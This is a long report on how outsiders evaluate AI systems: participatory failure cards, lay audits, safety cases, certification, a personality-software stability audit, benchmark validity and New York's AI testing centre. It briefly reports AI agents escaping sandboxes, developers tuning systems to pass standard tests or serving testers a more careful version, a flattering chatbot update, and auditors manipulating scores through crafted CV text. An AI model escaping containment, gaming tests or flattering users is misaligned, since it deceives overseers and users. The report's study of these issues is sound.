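The guidebook is mainly for an agency's own staff. For *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) worked with people affected by a system already in use. An American county had used an algorithm for more than three years to help decide which homeless people should get housing first. For an applicant who stays homeless for another year, the algorithm estimates the chances of more than four emergency room visits, a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking.

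These predictions use records of the services a person has used, which are a poor measure of need. Someone who avoids hospitals because of the bills, or because they were mistreated in one, can look less vulnerable than they are. One of the cards illustrates this with a comic strip about a character called Charlie. A worker who saw it said there were lots of people like Charlie.

A workshop uses three sets of cards:

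1. Onboarding Cards explain how the algorithm reaches a decision.
2. Seven Failure Cards each show one way it can go wrong, in four comic panels, and ask what could be done for the person in the story.
3. Mitigation Cards suggest possible remedies, some of them from earlier workshops.

Tang and colleagues chose comics because some participants had difficulty reading. Two local service providers helped design the cards and collected 45 real cases, which the team turned into seven invented stories to protect people's privacy. Each session included only one kind of participant, such as frontline workers. Ideas passed from one group to the next on the Mitigation Cards, so a homeless man could make a suggestion to the people who process applications without having to face them.

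The 22 participants were 11 people with experience of homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. One man related a card to his own case. He had come from another county, and the algorithm had misjudged him because the local records contained nothing about him. A worker proposed counting treatment by street medical teams the same way as hospital visits. The idea is practical because these teams already keep records and see people who avoid hospitals.

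Workers also described how they already get around the algorithm. They raise doubtful scores at regular case conferences, and a small group had written its own assessment questions. One worker tells applicants that too many people are waiting, rather than that they don't qualify. Tang and colleagues present this as a more considerate way to give bad news, which it may be, but it also hides the algorithm's part in the decision from applicants who might have wanted to challenge it.

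Several participants doubted that the county needed the algorithm at all. One wanted more shelters and hospitals, and another thought the real problem was unemployment. Their doubts count in the method's favour, because cards about living with an algorithm's failures could easily have made the algorithm seem inevitable.

The study is weaker evidence that the cards improve people's understanding. Participants said they understood the failures better, but the researchers did not test their knowledge before and after. The study also does not report any change to the algorithm. The researchers worked independently of the county and told participants so. That probably helped participants speak freely, but it also meant nobody in the room could promise to act on a suggestion. Tang and colleagues call their work a "proof-of-concept".

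The cards have had some use since then. According to the Block Center's *CommunityAI*, social-work students at the University of Pittsburgh are learning the method, and a National Science Foundation grant has paid for partnerships elsewhere in the country. One partner, a mental health non-profit in New Jersey, worked with the team on PeerCoPilot, a chatbot that helps support workers draw up plans with clients and check which benefits they can claim. The Block Center, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helped fund the project, so its account is not independent. The chatbot also differs from what the Pittsburgh-area participants might have hoped for, which was a fairer way to allocate housing.

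CASMI's contribution to the cards is unclear. The centre lists them among its outcomes, but the paper's acknowledgements credit the National Science Foundation, the accountancy firm PwC and others for funding, and do not mention CASMI.

### Audits by people without technical training

Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a British project led by the University of Glasgow, aims to have lay people audit AI systems. It runs from March 2024 to March 2028. The University of Strathclyde, another member, says the project has £3.5 million in funding and includes seven universities and 28 partner organisations.

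One of the systems studied by Responsible AI UK's PHAWM project is SPARRA, which predicts how likely a person is to need emergency admission to hospital within a year. SPARRA makes a new prediction every month for about 80% of people living in Scotland. *PHAWM* explains that experts have already found bias in it, but that the detailed data are not public, which makes it hard for anyone else to check. The project aims to involve patients, health professionals and managers in the audit. Its other subjects include a search engine, museum and library collections, and AI-written Wikipedia articles in languages with few editors.

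In February 2026 the project released its auditing tool for free, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026). The recruitment site AcademicJobs' *University of Glasgow Launches Free PHAWM Workbench for AI Safety Auditing* describes how an audit works. The person who starts the audit explains in plain language what the system is for, what goes into it and what comes out, then invites users and people the system affects to take part. The participants turn their concerns into measures, test the system and decide whether it passes.

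A patient auditing a system like SPARRA might worry that people who rarely see a doctor look healthier in the records than they are. To test this, the group could compare how often the system misses emergency admissions among people with few appointments and among people with many. Choosing this comparison takes some statistical skill, so the group would probably need help from an expert or well-designed software. The group must also decide how large a gap counts as a failure. The patient's opinion on this matters as much as the statistician's, because the question is what risk people should have to accept.

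O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025), who are developing the project's methodology, say an audit should identify harms and risks, check that the model behaves as expected, and establish trust. These purposes can conflict. A hospital that wants the public to trust its software has a reason to prefer an audit that finds little wrong, so it matters who starts the audit and who chooses the participants.

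The project has tried the approach on real systems. *Empowering non-experts to create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, described a study in which members of the public evaluated the possible effects of two applications. Quinn's *Public Input Could Make AI Fairer, Glasgow Study Finds* reported that they could spot risks that technical audits routinely overlook. That is believable, but lay auditors can raise false alarms, just as filters can. A stronger test would ask lay people and experts to audit the same system separately, then check how many of each group's concerns were justified.

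PHAWM's partner organisations helped to develop the workbench in workshops, which makes it more likely to suit their needs. The evidence so far seems to concern development and trials, rather than organisations choosing the tool for their own decisions and changing a system because of the result.

### Making somebody argue that a system is safe

People use the guidebook, the cards and lay audits mostly to look for what could go wrong. A safety case instead requires the organisation to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants.

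Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to book routine appointments for adults. The main claim of its safety case is that the chatbot is safe for this job at this clinic. That claim depends on several narrower ones, each with its own evidence:

- The chatbot can't cancel another patient's appointment. The evidence is a software rule that checks every cancellation, and a record of attempts to get past it.
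- It passes urgent symptoms to a nurse. The evidence is a test on 2,000 messages that nurses have labelled.
- Staff notice quickly when it stops working. The evidence is the result of three unannounced drills.

A reviewer then looks for gaps. For example, the 2,000 messages might include none from patients who describe a heart attack as "a funny feeling". The second claim would then lack support, however well the chatbot scored. This omission is easier to see in a safety case than in a long test report because the clinic has to say which claim each piece of evidence supports.

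Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved and may collect only favourable evidence. An independent reviewer can reduce this problem, especially one with the authority to refuse approval. A safety case also applies only to the stated use. If the clinic later lets the chatbot answer questions about medicines, it needs a new argument, because the old one does not cover medical advice. A good record in railways would not show that safety cases work for chatbots, whose users can type anything.

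### A mark that buyers look for

All these methods depend on an organisation's willingness to use them. In CASMI's white paper, Einarsson and colleagues suggest a commercial reason to do so. They compare AI audits with the work of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which became the accepted judge of whether an electrical product was safe. People want to see UL's mark because it means a product has met scientific standards, so manufacturers have a reason to submit their products for testing, even though UL is not a regulator and can't stop anyone using a dangerous product. AI developers could seek a similar mark.

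UL funded CASMI, so the centre was recommending its sponsor's model. However, participants in its workshop also repeatedly proposed audits.

A toaster stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a company can change a chatbot overnight for everyone who uses it. If a laboratory had certified ChatGPT in March 2025, users could not have relied on that certification to judge the flattering version that OpenAI released in April. People also find new uses for a chatbot. Someone who chose it to draft business letters may later ask it for advice about a divorce.

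Testing could continue after certification. A laboratory could certify a particular version for a particular use, and the developer could run a standard set of tests before each update and send any large change back to the laboratory. After release, the developer would report incidents, and the laboratory could withdraw the certification if there were too many. Much of this is practical because repeating a software test requires few resources.

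Someone would still have to decide which changes are large. A few new words in a system prompt could affect users more than a new model does. Developers would also learn the standard tests and might train their systems to pass them. Repeating the tests helps only if they measure the right thing, which OpenAI's tests of the April update did not.

Testing a single phone in a laboratory also can't show whether word completion is making everyone write alike, because that requires comparing the writing of many users over time.

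Einarsson and colleagues also expect too much of an audit. An audit can show only that certain tests found no problem, but they suggest that a developer could use one to prove that a system is free from known harms, so that people could use the system without worrying about liability. If passing the audit also protected the developer from lawsuits, the developer would have less reason to look for harms that nobody has listed yet.

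Developers would probably pay for these audits, and some would look for a lenient auditor. Reputation can limit this when harm is easy to trace. If certified toasters keep catching fire, investigators can identify the cause, and the mark loses its value. But a person who slowly loses confidence in her own writing may never connect it with her phone, so the reputation of the auditor who approved the software wouldn't suffer. A private mark is therefore likely to work better for sudden, visible harms than for the gradual ones that worry Hammond.

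Universities may help create such a mark. PHAWM is working towards a certification framework, and the University of Strathclyde said the team was developing training and support for certification. The plan could combine lay auditing with UL's model, but buyers would still have to learn to ask for the certificate.

### Why toolkits go unused

Studies of responsible-AI toolkits give some reasons to expect low use. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) found that AI ethics toolkits mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual engineers, even when they call for a wider range of people to take part. An engineer who follows such a toolkit may conclude that a system shouldn't exist, but she seldom has the power to cancel it. Kawakami and colleagues designed the guidebook with agency staff partly because earlier research they cite suggests that adoption of toolkits in organisations is low.

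Small inconveniences can also discourage people from using a toolkit. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) describes a toolkit that helps designers weigh the values and harms of an idea for an AI product. Its developers moved it into FigJam, the online whiteboard where designers already work, so that designers wouldn't have to switch programs. Participants preferred a simpler, more static version, although the developers had assumed that interactive features would help people think. These findings also come from a design study and don't show that companies adopted the toolkit.

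Lack of awareness may be less of an obstacle, at least for well-known guidance. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) asked public-sector workers in several countries whether they had heard of specific guidelines and laws. Awareness of three international ones, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, was relatively high in every region. But workers who recognise a document's title may not have read it, and even those who have may have no say in what their agency buys.

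The Adelaide centre refers to ten national guardrails that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources identified as a foundation for safe and responsible use of AI. The University of Adelaide notes, however, that there is no universally agreed set of principles. A shared national list could save each organisation from writing its own, but its practical value depends on whether anyone checks that organisations follow it.

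### Whether the law can create demand

Organisations have a stronger reason to use a toolkit if it helps them meet a legal duty. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) presents a free toolkit built around the European Union's AI Act. Its seven sections contain tasks linked to the Act's requirements. In one section, a team examines its own composition and values, looks critically at the problem it wants to solve and justifies using AI for it. Completing the tasks also gives the team a record that can help show compliance.

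The developers hope that people who come for the compliance record will also think about justice, but the toolkit doesn't force them to. A company in a hurry could give the shortest acceptable answer to each question. Kawakami and colleagues had the same worry, so they avoided yes-or-no questions. Legal pressure may therefore make toolkit use more common but more superficial. Even so, a reluctant team that has to write down why it needs AI may notice that it has no good reason.

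When the guidebook came out in 2024, American public agencies had no general duty to document their early discussions about AI. Kawakami and colleagues thought such outside pressure might help, and planned to link their questions to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Some states had already regulated particular uses of AI. Einarsson and colleagues mention an Illinois law on AI in hiring and a Colorado ban on insurers using algorithms to discriminate.

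A ban on discrimination gives an insurer a reason to test its software, but the insurer can keep the results private. A law requiring an outside audit would bring in someone with less to lose from unfavourable results. It would also guarantee work for auditors before anyone had agreed on what a good audit is. Participants in CASMI's workshop expected legislation to be necessary, but thought it unrealistic to expect well-judged laws until a safety community had identified the harms to target. Einarsson and colleagues still wanted researchers to develop audits quickly, without waiting for legislators.

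Public agencies can also impose guardrails as customers, without waiting for a new law. One policy advocate in the Failure Cards workshops suggested requiring impact assessments or audits when an agency buys an AI tool. A county could write this into its contracts and refuse to pay until an independent auditor had examined the system. The county has far more bargaining power before it pays than after relying on the software for three years to allocate housing.

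## How well can university researchers test systems they do not own?

University researchers usually have no contract with the company whose product they want to test, and no right to see how the product works internally. They can still learn a good deal as paying customers, as a New York University team did with two hiring tools for about $3,000.

### A personality test that depended on the file format

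In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two programs marketed as able to work out a job applicant's personality from a CV or LinkedIn profile. CASMI lists the audit among its outcomes. Employers can use either program to rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal candidate. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI between 80% and 100%, but neither company explained how it got its figure.

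The auditors could not check these figures directly because they had no access to the models or the training data, and there is no agreed true score for an applicant's personality to compare the results with. Psychologists also disagree about whether personality tests belong in hiring. The team therefore tested the assumption, which both companies had to make, that an applicant's score stays much the same when nothing relevant about the applicant has changed.

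Psychologists call this reliability. If a bathroom scale shows 60 kilograms and a minute later shows 90, anyone can see that it isn't measuring weight, even without knowing the correct weight. Reliability doesn't prove that a measurement is correct, since a scale stuck at 60 would also be reliable. But an unreliable measurement can't be valid, so an outsider can refute a company's claim without knowing how its program works.

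The team recruited 94 graduate students, mostly in computing, engineering and data science, who supplied CVs, LinkedIn profiles and Twitter accounts. The auditors made several versions of each CV, changing one feature at a time, and ran them through the programs between November 2020 and September 2021. For each pair of versions, they measured the correlation between the students' rankings on each personality trait, where 1 means the rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated. By a common standard in psychology, a test needs a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, to be used for decisions about individuals.

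The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the traits that each program scores.

| What differed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Link to LinkedIn added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same CV, one month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

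When the auditors submitted a CV as a PDF instead of plain text, Crystal's score for "steadiness" roughly doubled for two students, from about 30 to about 60, and fell by about half for two others. If a recruiter had interviewed only applicants who scored above 50, the file format would have determined which of these four got an interview.

The strongest evidence in the table is Crystal's low correlation between CVs and LinkedIn profiles, because the auditors collected both at nearly the same time and scored them on the same day. Other rows are weaker evidence. People edit their LinkedIn profiles over several months, so a change in the score might partly reflect new information. The auditors ran the CVs with and without a LinkedIn link about four months apart, and Humantic AI's software may have changed in between. Humantic AI's figures for CVs against LinkedIn profiles cover only the 27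 students whose CVs did not mention LinkedIn.

The team also found a fault it had not been looking for. When a CV contained both an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, Humantic AI connected the two permanently. From then on, a page that was blank except for that address received the same personality scores as the profile. In one case the program connected a student's profile to a referee's email address. The auditors also changed the score of a connected LinkedIn profile by submitting a CV that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", which suggests that a malicious rival could do the same to another applicant. Humantic AI's opt-out form seemed to have no effect.

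The audit did not follow anyone through a real job application, so it doesn't show that the programs kept people from getting jobs. Its participants were a small and unusually technical group, and it examined only the numerical scores, although a recruiter may pay more attention to the written descriptions that accompany them. These gaps limit what the audit shows about harm, but they weaken its evidence against the companies' claims much less, because a valid test should work for graduate students in New York as well as for anyone else.

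### What has happened since

These results describe two programs as they were in 2020 and 2021, and either company may have fixed the faults since. Rhea and colleagues published their software so that others could repeat the audit or apply it to other products. Julia Stoyanovich, one of the auditors, later led the work on Virny, which also measures stability but requires access to the model and its data. The older method of changing the input and watching the output is still the practical way to test a product behind a company's website.

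New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers there use in hiring. Such an audit would not necessarily catch the faults in the table. A program that assigned scores at random would favour no group on average, so it could pass a test for bias and still be worthless to employers and applicants.

According to CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Mona Sloane, another of the auditors, argued more broadly at a CASMI workshop in July 2023 that purely technical audits can leave a tool's basic assumptions unexamined, a fault known as "audit-washing". One hiring tool, for example, scores applicants on games drawn from neuroscience. An auditor can check whether men and women do equally well at the games without checking whether the games are relevant to the job. The same objection applies in part to the stability audit. Even if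 Crystal had scored every student consistently, an employer would still have needed a reason to think that "steadiness" makes someone a better accountant.

### What an outsider gives up

Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined because they wanted to avoid a conflict of interest. Accepting might have given them access to the data, the model's features and the reasons for its design. Without that access, they could show that the scores changed but often had to guess why.

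The decision was probably right for this audit, since its main question needed only inputs and outputs. It would be wrong for some others, because nobody outside the company could check whether the people in its training data resembled the people applying for jobs. An auditor who works for the company can see such data but has a reason to report good news. A joint audit falls between the two, and its value depends on who decides what to publish.

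A company may also know that outsiders are auditing its system. Rhea and colleagues had no reason to believe that Humantic AI changed its model after discovering the audit, but they could not rule it out. A company could in principle give a known tester's account a more careful version of its product. Testers can reduce this risk by comparing results from several ordinary accounts, if the company's rules allow it.

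### From four numbers to any text at all

Crystal gives each applicant four numbers, which makes two results easy to compare. A general-purpose chatbot produces text on any subject and may answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular question in 1% of attempts, a researcher who asks it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.99¹⁰⁰). She would need to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those attempts would test only one wording of the question, and people will phrase it in thousands of ways.

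A university researcher also has to recognise a bad answer. At the CASMI workshop, Remi Denton, a researcher at Google, described a study in which 56 people with disabilities held conversations with chatbots. The chatbots focused on physical disabilities and the wish to be cured. Asked for a story about a disabled person completing a task, one wrote about a man without legs who becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy two new legs. The participants found such stories over the top and unrealistic. A filter for abusive language would probably not flag them, and a researcher with no experience of disability might find them uplifting.

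In a second study, people who knew the cultures of Bangladesh, India and Pakistan evaluated image generators. The generators did not recognise Heer Ranjha, a famous subject from South Asian folklore, and produced Western images for prompts such as one for a genius at work. In both studies, people found problems using knowledge that the testers might have lacked. In principle, neither study needed the company's permission, because anyone could use the products.

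Such studies are hard to compare. If 56 other people talk to next year's chatbot and complain less, the chatbot may have improved, or the new participants may have asked easier questions. A benchmark solves this by putting the same questions to every system, but someone has to decide in advance on the questions and what counts as a good answer.

### Does a safety score measure safety?

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. A test can have a precise scoring rule and thousands of items and still lack it.

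*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of harm assessments that search for particular words. Such a test might count every text that contains "self-harm" as unsafe, whether it is a public-health campaign, an advertisement for a therapy service or a message that encourages someone to hurt herself. It would also miss encouragement that avoids the term. Because the score measures vocabulary, a developer could improve it by training a chatbot never to mention self-harm, which would make the chatbot useless to someone who needed to talk about it. Adding another 10,000 texts would make the score more precise, but it would still measure only vocabulary.

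An accurate score can also leave out information that users need. Schwartz and Waters mention a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning that 11% of a system's answers contain invented facts. A hospital would want to know what the questions were about and whether the people who asked them noticed the errors. A wrong date in a birthday poem does no harm, and a wrong drug dose may do none if a pharmacist spots it. But the benchmark checks only the system's answers, not whether anyone catches the errors in them.

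Reva Schwartz, then at NIST, had made a similar point at the CASMI workshop in 2023. She said a system may be secure and easy to interpret, but it can't be trustworthy unless it is also valid and reliable.

### When the right answer is wrong

Construct validity also matters for systems that make predictions about people, because testers compare the predictions with a record of what happened, and that record is often only a proxy for what users care about. For example, the cost of care is a proxy for health. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), by Luke Guerdan and colleagues, identifies five ways a proxy can mislead, and CASMI lists the paper among its outcomes. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), from the same group, deals with three problems that can occur together: errors in the recorded outcome, the effects of treatment, and selection by earlier decision-makers.

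A hospital might use software to predict which patients will soon need emergency admission. Its records may be wrong about some patients, such as a man who collapsed on holiday and went to a hospital in another region. They may also leave out people whose outcomes nobody recorded because of an earlier policy, and those people may differ from the rest.

The effects of treatment are harder to spot, because every entry in the record can be correct. Suppose that 100 patients would all need emergency admission without help. Nurses visit 50 of them, and the visits keep 40 out of hospital, so the record shows 60 admissions. Software that correctly flagged all 100 patients as at risk would appear to have raised 40 false alarms. Software that rated those 40 patients as safe and flagged the other 60 would get a perfect score, and a hospital that trusted it might cancel the visits that were keeping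 the 40 well.

Guerdan and colleagues developed a method that corrects for all three problems together. They tested it on data from randomised trials in healthcare and employment, and found that models correcting for only one problem remained considerably unreliable. The method requires some knowledge of how the proxy goes wrong, which the group found a way to estimate in some cases. Either way, outside testers are at a disadvantage because they lack the hospital's knowledge of which patients the nurses visited. A university team with only a table of predictions and admissions may not even know that there were any visits.

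The problem also affects research on how people work with AI predictions. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments of this kind and found that only a small fraction looked at factors related to misleading proxies. Researchers might conclude that doctors made better decisions with the software when they had shown only that the doctors agreed more often with the record.

### Why keep using imperfect benchmarks?

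Even severe critics of benchmarks want to keep them. Schwartz and Waters describe capability benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, and intend their own method to supplement them. A university group can rerun a benchmark within days of an update, while a study of several hundred users might take a year and produce results about a product that nobody uses any more.

A narrow test can also be decisive when it checks for something every good system must have. The hiring audit showed that Crystal was not a valid personality test by finding that its results depended on whether the applicant saved a CV as a PDF. It didn't need to measure whether Crystal could find good employees. Similarly, if a chatbot for teenagers explains how to hide an eating disorder from a parent, the operator has a reason to withdraw it whatever its other scores.

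This defence doesn't apply to every benchmark. A chatbot that fails a test that searches its answer for the words "self-harm" may still have given excellent advice, so failing is no evidence of danger. Before relying on a result, a reader should ask whether a safe system could have failed the test or an unsafe one could have passed it. On most benchmarks, an unsafe system could pass.

### Watching people use the system

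Schwartz and Waters propose to study AI systems in use on a large scale. Their project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), belongs to a consortium at Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI. Gabriella Waters uses the term "user entropy" for the varied and unpredictable ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a system to their own purposes. FRAME intends to measure this variation, which benchmarks try to remove.

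Schwartz and Waters imagine transport companies that want to know which parts of planning routes, handling disruptions and notifying customers they could safely leave to AI. The study would work roughly as follows:

1. The companies and FRAME's researchers write realistic tasks.
2. A large panel of people does the tasks remotely with a commercial AI system. FRAME records whether they used it, how many steps they took and whether they overrode its suggestions.
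3. The participants describe what happened, including any point at which they became confused or gave up.
4. A program runs the same tasks with scripted messages and no human user.
5. People and a language model each classify both sets of sessions, using the same scoring guide.

If the scripted sessions go well but half the panel abandons the task, the companies have learned something they would have missed with a benchmark. The AI may be able to reroute a bus perfectly when someone describes the problem clearly, but a dispatcher with three phones ringing might seldom describe it that way.

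FRAME plans to publish some of its results regularly, as indicators that organisations can compare. These would cover how much people use a system, how it affects their tasks, how results differ between groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation and longer-term effects on culture. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace field study to show why observation matters. The study found that employees juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and found their days more intense and fragmented. Tests of what the AI could do might instead have led managers to expect a gain in productivity.

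The proposal suits universities because it needs only the access that any customer has and does not rely on the vendor's figures. Schwartz and Waters claim that it will improve several kinds of validity, including construct validity. That is plausible, but it is still a prediction, because FRAME was still developing the infrastructure when they wrote the paper.

One reason for doubt is that the participants will be doing set tasks. Someone asked to get advice about an invented debt won't worry if the advice is bad. FRAME will also use substitute tasks for the riskiest subjects to protect participants. This is the right ethical choice, but it will make the study least realistic where the possible harm is greatest. Participants' reports are also limited because people who rely too much on a system may not notice that they do. The records of who overrode the system's suggestions should help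 with this.

Sponsoring organisations will support the trials and help to design the tasks, so they could influence which questions are studied, as company funding can at the centres. FRAME says that academic and community-oriented standards will govern its methods. Those standards may protect the results from interference, but they can't make a sponsor fund research into questions it would rather avoid.

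### New York's testing centre

The most ambitious recent attempt at outside testing is in New York State. The State University of New York (SUNY, 2026) announced on 21 January that its Binghamton campus would open a centre for research on AI responsibility. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial-data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million. The $55 million total is nearly eight times what UL originally committed to CASMI.

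The EIN Presswire announcement *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* describes the Binghamton centre as the first independent AI research centre at any American public university. That claim depends on an unusually strict meaning of "independent", since Virginia State is also a public university and already has a centre for responsible AI.

The original plan was for a conventional centre. Binghamton would search nationally for a director and researchers and, according to the student newspaper Pipe Dream, find temporary premises over the summer. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul launched the testing programme on 10 November 2026, the plan had become a statewide network called the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that more than 80 scientists will take part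 while remaining at their own institutions. The interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. A network can start work sooner than a centre that must first hire everyone, but the scientists' other jobs may limit their time for testing.

The researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Morrisett wants to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes by adapting formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what software can and can't do. The centre will also train specialists (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*) and plans to develop measurements and standards that policymakers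 can use.

Most of the announced research areas concern the systems themselves, including their mathematical limits, hardware and whether they behave as their developers intended. None is about how using AI changes a person over time. Hochul nevertheless presented the centre partly as a way to protect children, saying she wanted to be able to look parents in the eye.

### Computing is not the same as access

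NYCAIRR will use Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York's universities access to advanced computers. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that Empire AI has about $340 million in public funding and $160 million from private investors. The total has grown over several budgets. In May 2025, Governor Hochul secured $90 million to expand the computing and add new members, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Expanding Historic Empire AI Consortium*.

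About two-thirds of the money is therefore public, so the centre depends less on the industry than groups that rely on computing pledged by NVIDIA. Secunda, the centre's leading donor, also chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies its computers. That seems a milder conflict of interest than depending on a company whose products the centre tests, but the centre would benefit from publishing rules on who decides what it studies.

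A research team with its own computers can run any model whose developer has released the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It can attack such a model many thousands of times, look at what happens inside it and retrain it to see which changes matter. But many leading models run only on their developers' own systems. The team has to send questions to these models through the company's service, like any other customer, and cannot see inside them even if it has half a billion dollars' worth of computers.

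A related limit, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, is that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Engadget does not explain why this restriction exists. The claim is probably too strong if taken literally, because the hiring auditors discovered several undisclosed facts just by using the products. The centre could do the same with any chatbot on the market.

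Outside researchers without special access can't test a model before the company releases it. In April 2025, for example, they could have tested the flattering update to GPT-4o only once people were already using it. They also can't examine training data or the results of a company's internal tests. Researchers who start after release can help get a fault fixed, but they can't protect the first users from it.

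### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, will force companies to disclose more. According to JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, the act places safety and transparency requirements on developers of the most capable models and creates a state office to oversee them. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. From that date, they must also publish safety frameworks that set out how they manage serious risks. Covered developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

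The safety frameworks could be more useful to outside testers than they look. Rhea and colleagues built their audit around assumptions the companies had to make, and a published framework gives researchers many more such claims to test. If a developer writes that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks in any language, a team can test that claim in 30 languages and publish the results. A vague framework would give researchers much less to test, so developers may be tempted to promise as little as the law allows.

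Incident reports could help too, if the state shares them. Researchers who read that an agent had escaped a sandbox would know which weakness to look for in other companies' agents. But the duty to report applies to critical incidents, so slow harms will probably go unreported, as they do in the AI Incident Database.

The law does not solve the problem of unreleased models, as Engadget also points out. Developers can publish a framework and report incidents without letting an independent team test a model before its release. When the state announced the oversight office's first full-time employee in September 2026, Hochul said that New York might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). NYCAIRR will work with this office at the state's request, and the two could usefully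 agree on what a developer should let the centre see before a release.

### Protecting the testers

Humantic AI responded to the hiring audit by offering to help. Another company might have closed the auditors' accounts or threatened to sue them. Either could end a study on a small university budget, and the risk might deter a cautious researcher from starting one. New York doesn't require developers to tolerate outside tests, so a researcher who works through an ordinary account still depends on the company's goodwill.

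A law could protect people who test products in good faith, or companies could promise not to punish them. Either would have to define good faith carefully, because testing a safeguard often means trying to get past it, and someone who wants instructions for making a poison could claim to be doing research. The rules might require testers to report a dangerous fault to the company and wait before publishing the details. They should not let the company decide whether the findings are published, or the protection would be of little use for testing the companies that most need it.

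The hiring audit suggests what reasonable conduct looks like. An ethics board approved the study, and the students agreed to supply their data. The auditors used their own accounts, with real or made-up email addresses, to test how Humantic AI connected people's information. They removed identifying details from the students' CVs once they understood the risk. Requiring these steps of testers would exclude few serious researchers.

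NYCAIRR may need such protection less than others do, because a company that closed the centre's accounts would attract the attention of the governor and the office that enforces the RAISE Act. A doctoral student who finds the same fault with a $20 subscription has no comparable official support.

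## How is an AI system's effect on wellbeing measured?

Researchers can score a system against a list of things that make a life go well, as CASMI has tried to do, or use a questionnaire to ask people about one aspect of wellbeing, such as loneliness. Questionnaires have produced the better evidence so far, because researchers have used them in randomised trials. The results range from no effect to a large fall in symptoms of depression. But the trials mostly tested chatbots and provide little evidence of what a guardrail adds.

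### CASMI's Human Impact Scorecard

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023), written with CASMI's support, sets out to quantify a system's effect on human lives. Its scorecard is based on the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something, and it counts even if the person never uses it. For example, a woman who never criticises her government is still better off if she could do so safely.

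The scorecard draws on 12 capabilities: a life of natural length, bodily health, bodily integrity (such as freedom from assault), imagination and thought, sensation, emotion, practical reason (the ability to plan one's own life), affiliation with other people, care for other species, play, control over one's material conditions, and a healthy natural environment. Jenkins and Nericcio added the last one.

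An evaluator fills in the scorecard as follows:

1. Identify the field in which people will use the system, and that field's goals and values, as in CASMI's earlier framework.
2. Pick the capabilities closest to those goals. For medicine, these are a full life and bodily health.
3. Choose a measure for each capability and enter the system's effect on it.

An entry can be a number or a judgement in words. An entry for bodily health might be in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Effects on a person's mental life are harder to quantify, and Jenkins and Nericcio accept that a verbal judgement may be the best available. They use only verbal judgements for an imaginary app that prepares students for a law-school entrance test, and both verbal judgements and numbers for an imaginary app that directs drivers to parks.

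The report also works through three case studies, which it calls "lightly fictionalized", although CASMI describes them as "real-world". It gives no source for their figures. The case studies therefore show how the scorecard works but provide no evidence about any actual product.

In the medical case, a hospital must choose between two programs that look for diabetic eye disease in scans. With either program, each missed case loses the patient 2 QALYs and takes six hours of staff time, while each false alarm takes three hours. To compare the programs, the hospital must multiply these figures by the number of errors each one makes. Suppose that in a year program A misses 20 patients and raises 100 false alarms, while program B misses 30 and raises 50. Program A's errors would lose patients 40 QALYs and take 420 staff hours, compared with 60 QALYs and 330 hours for program B. Program A seems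 the clear choice, since it would save 20 QALYs for 90 extra hours of work.

In the second case, a company that predicts reoffending wants to know whether an extra employee should train the model or prepare its data. Preparing data scores better on all three measures (life expectancy, homelessness and employment), so the company doesn't have to weigh them against each other.

The third case does require weighing. The US Department of Homeland Security is choosing between two facial recognition products for a secure building:

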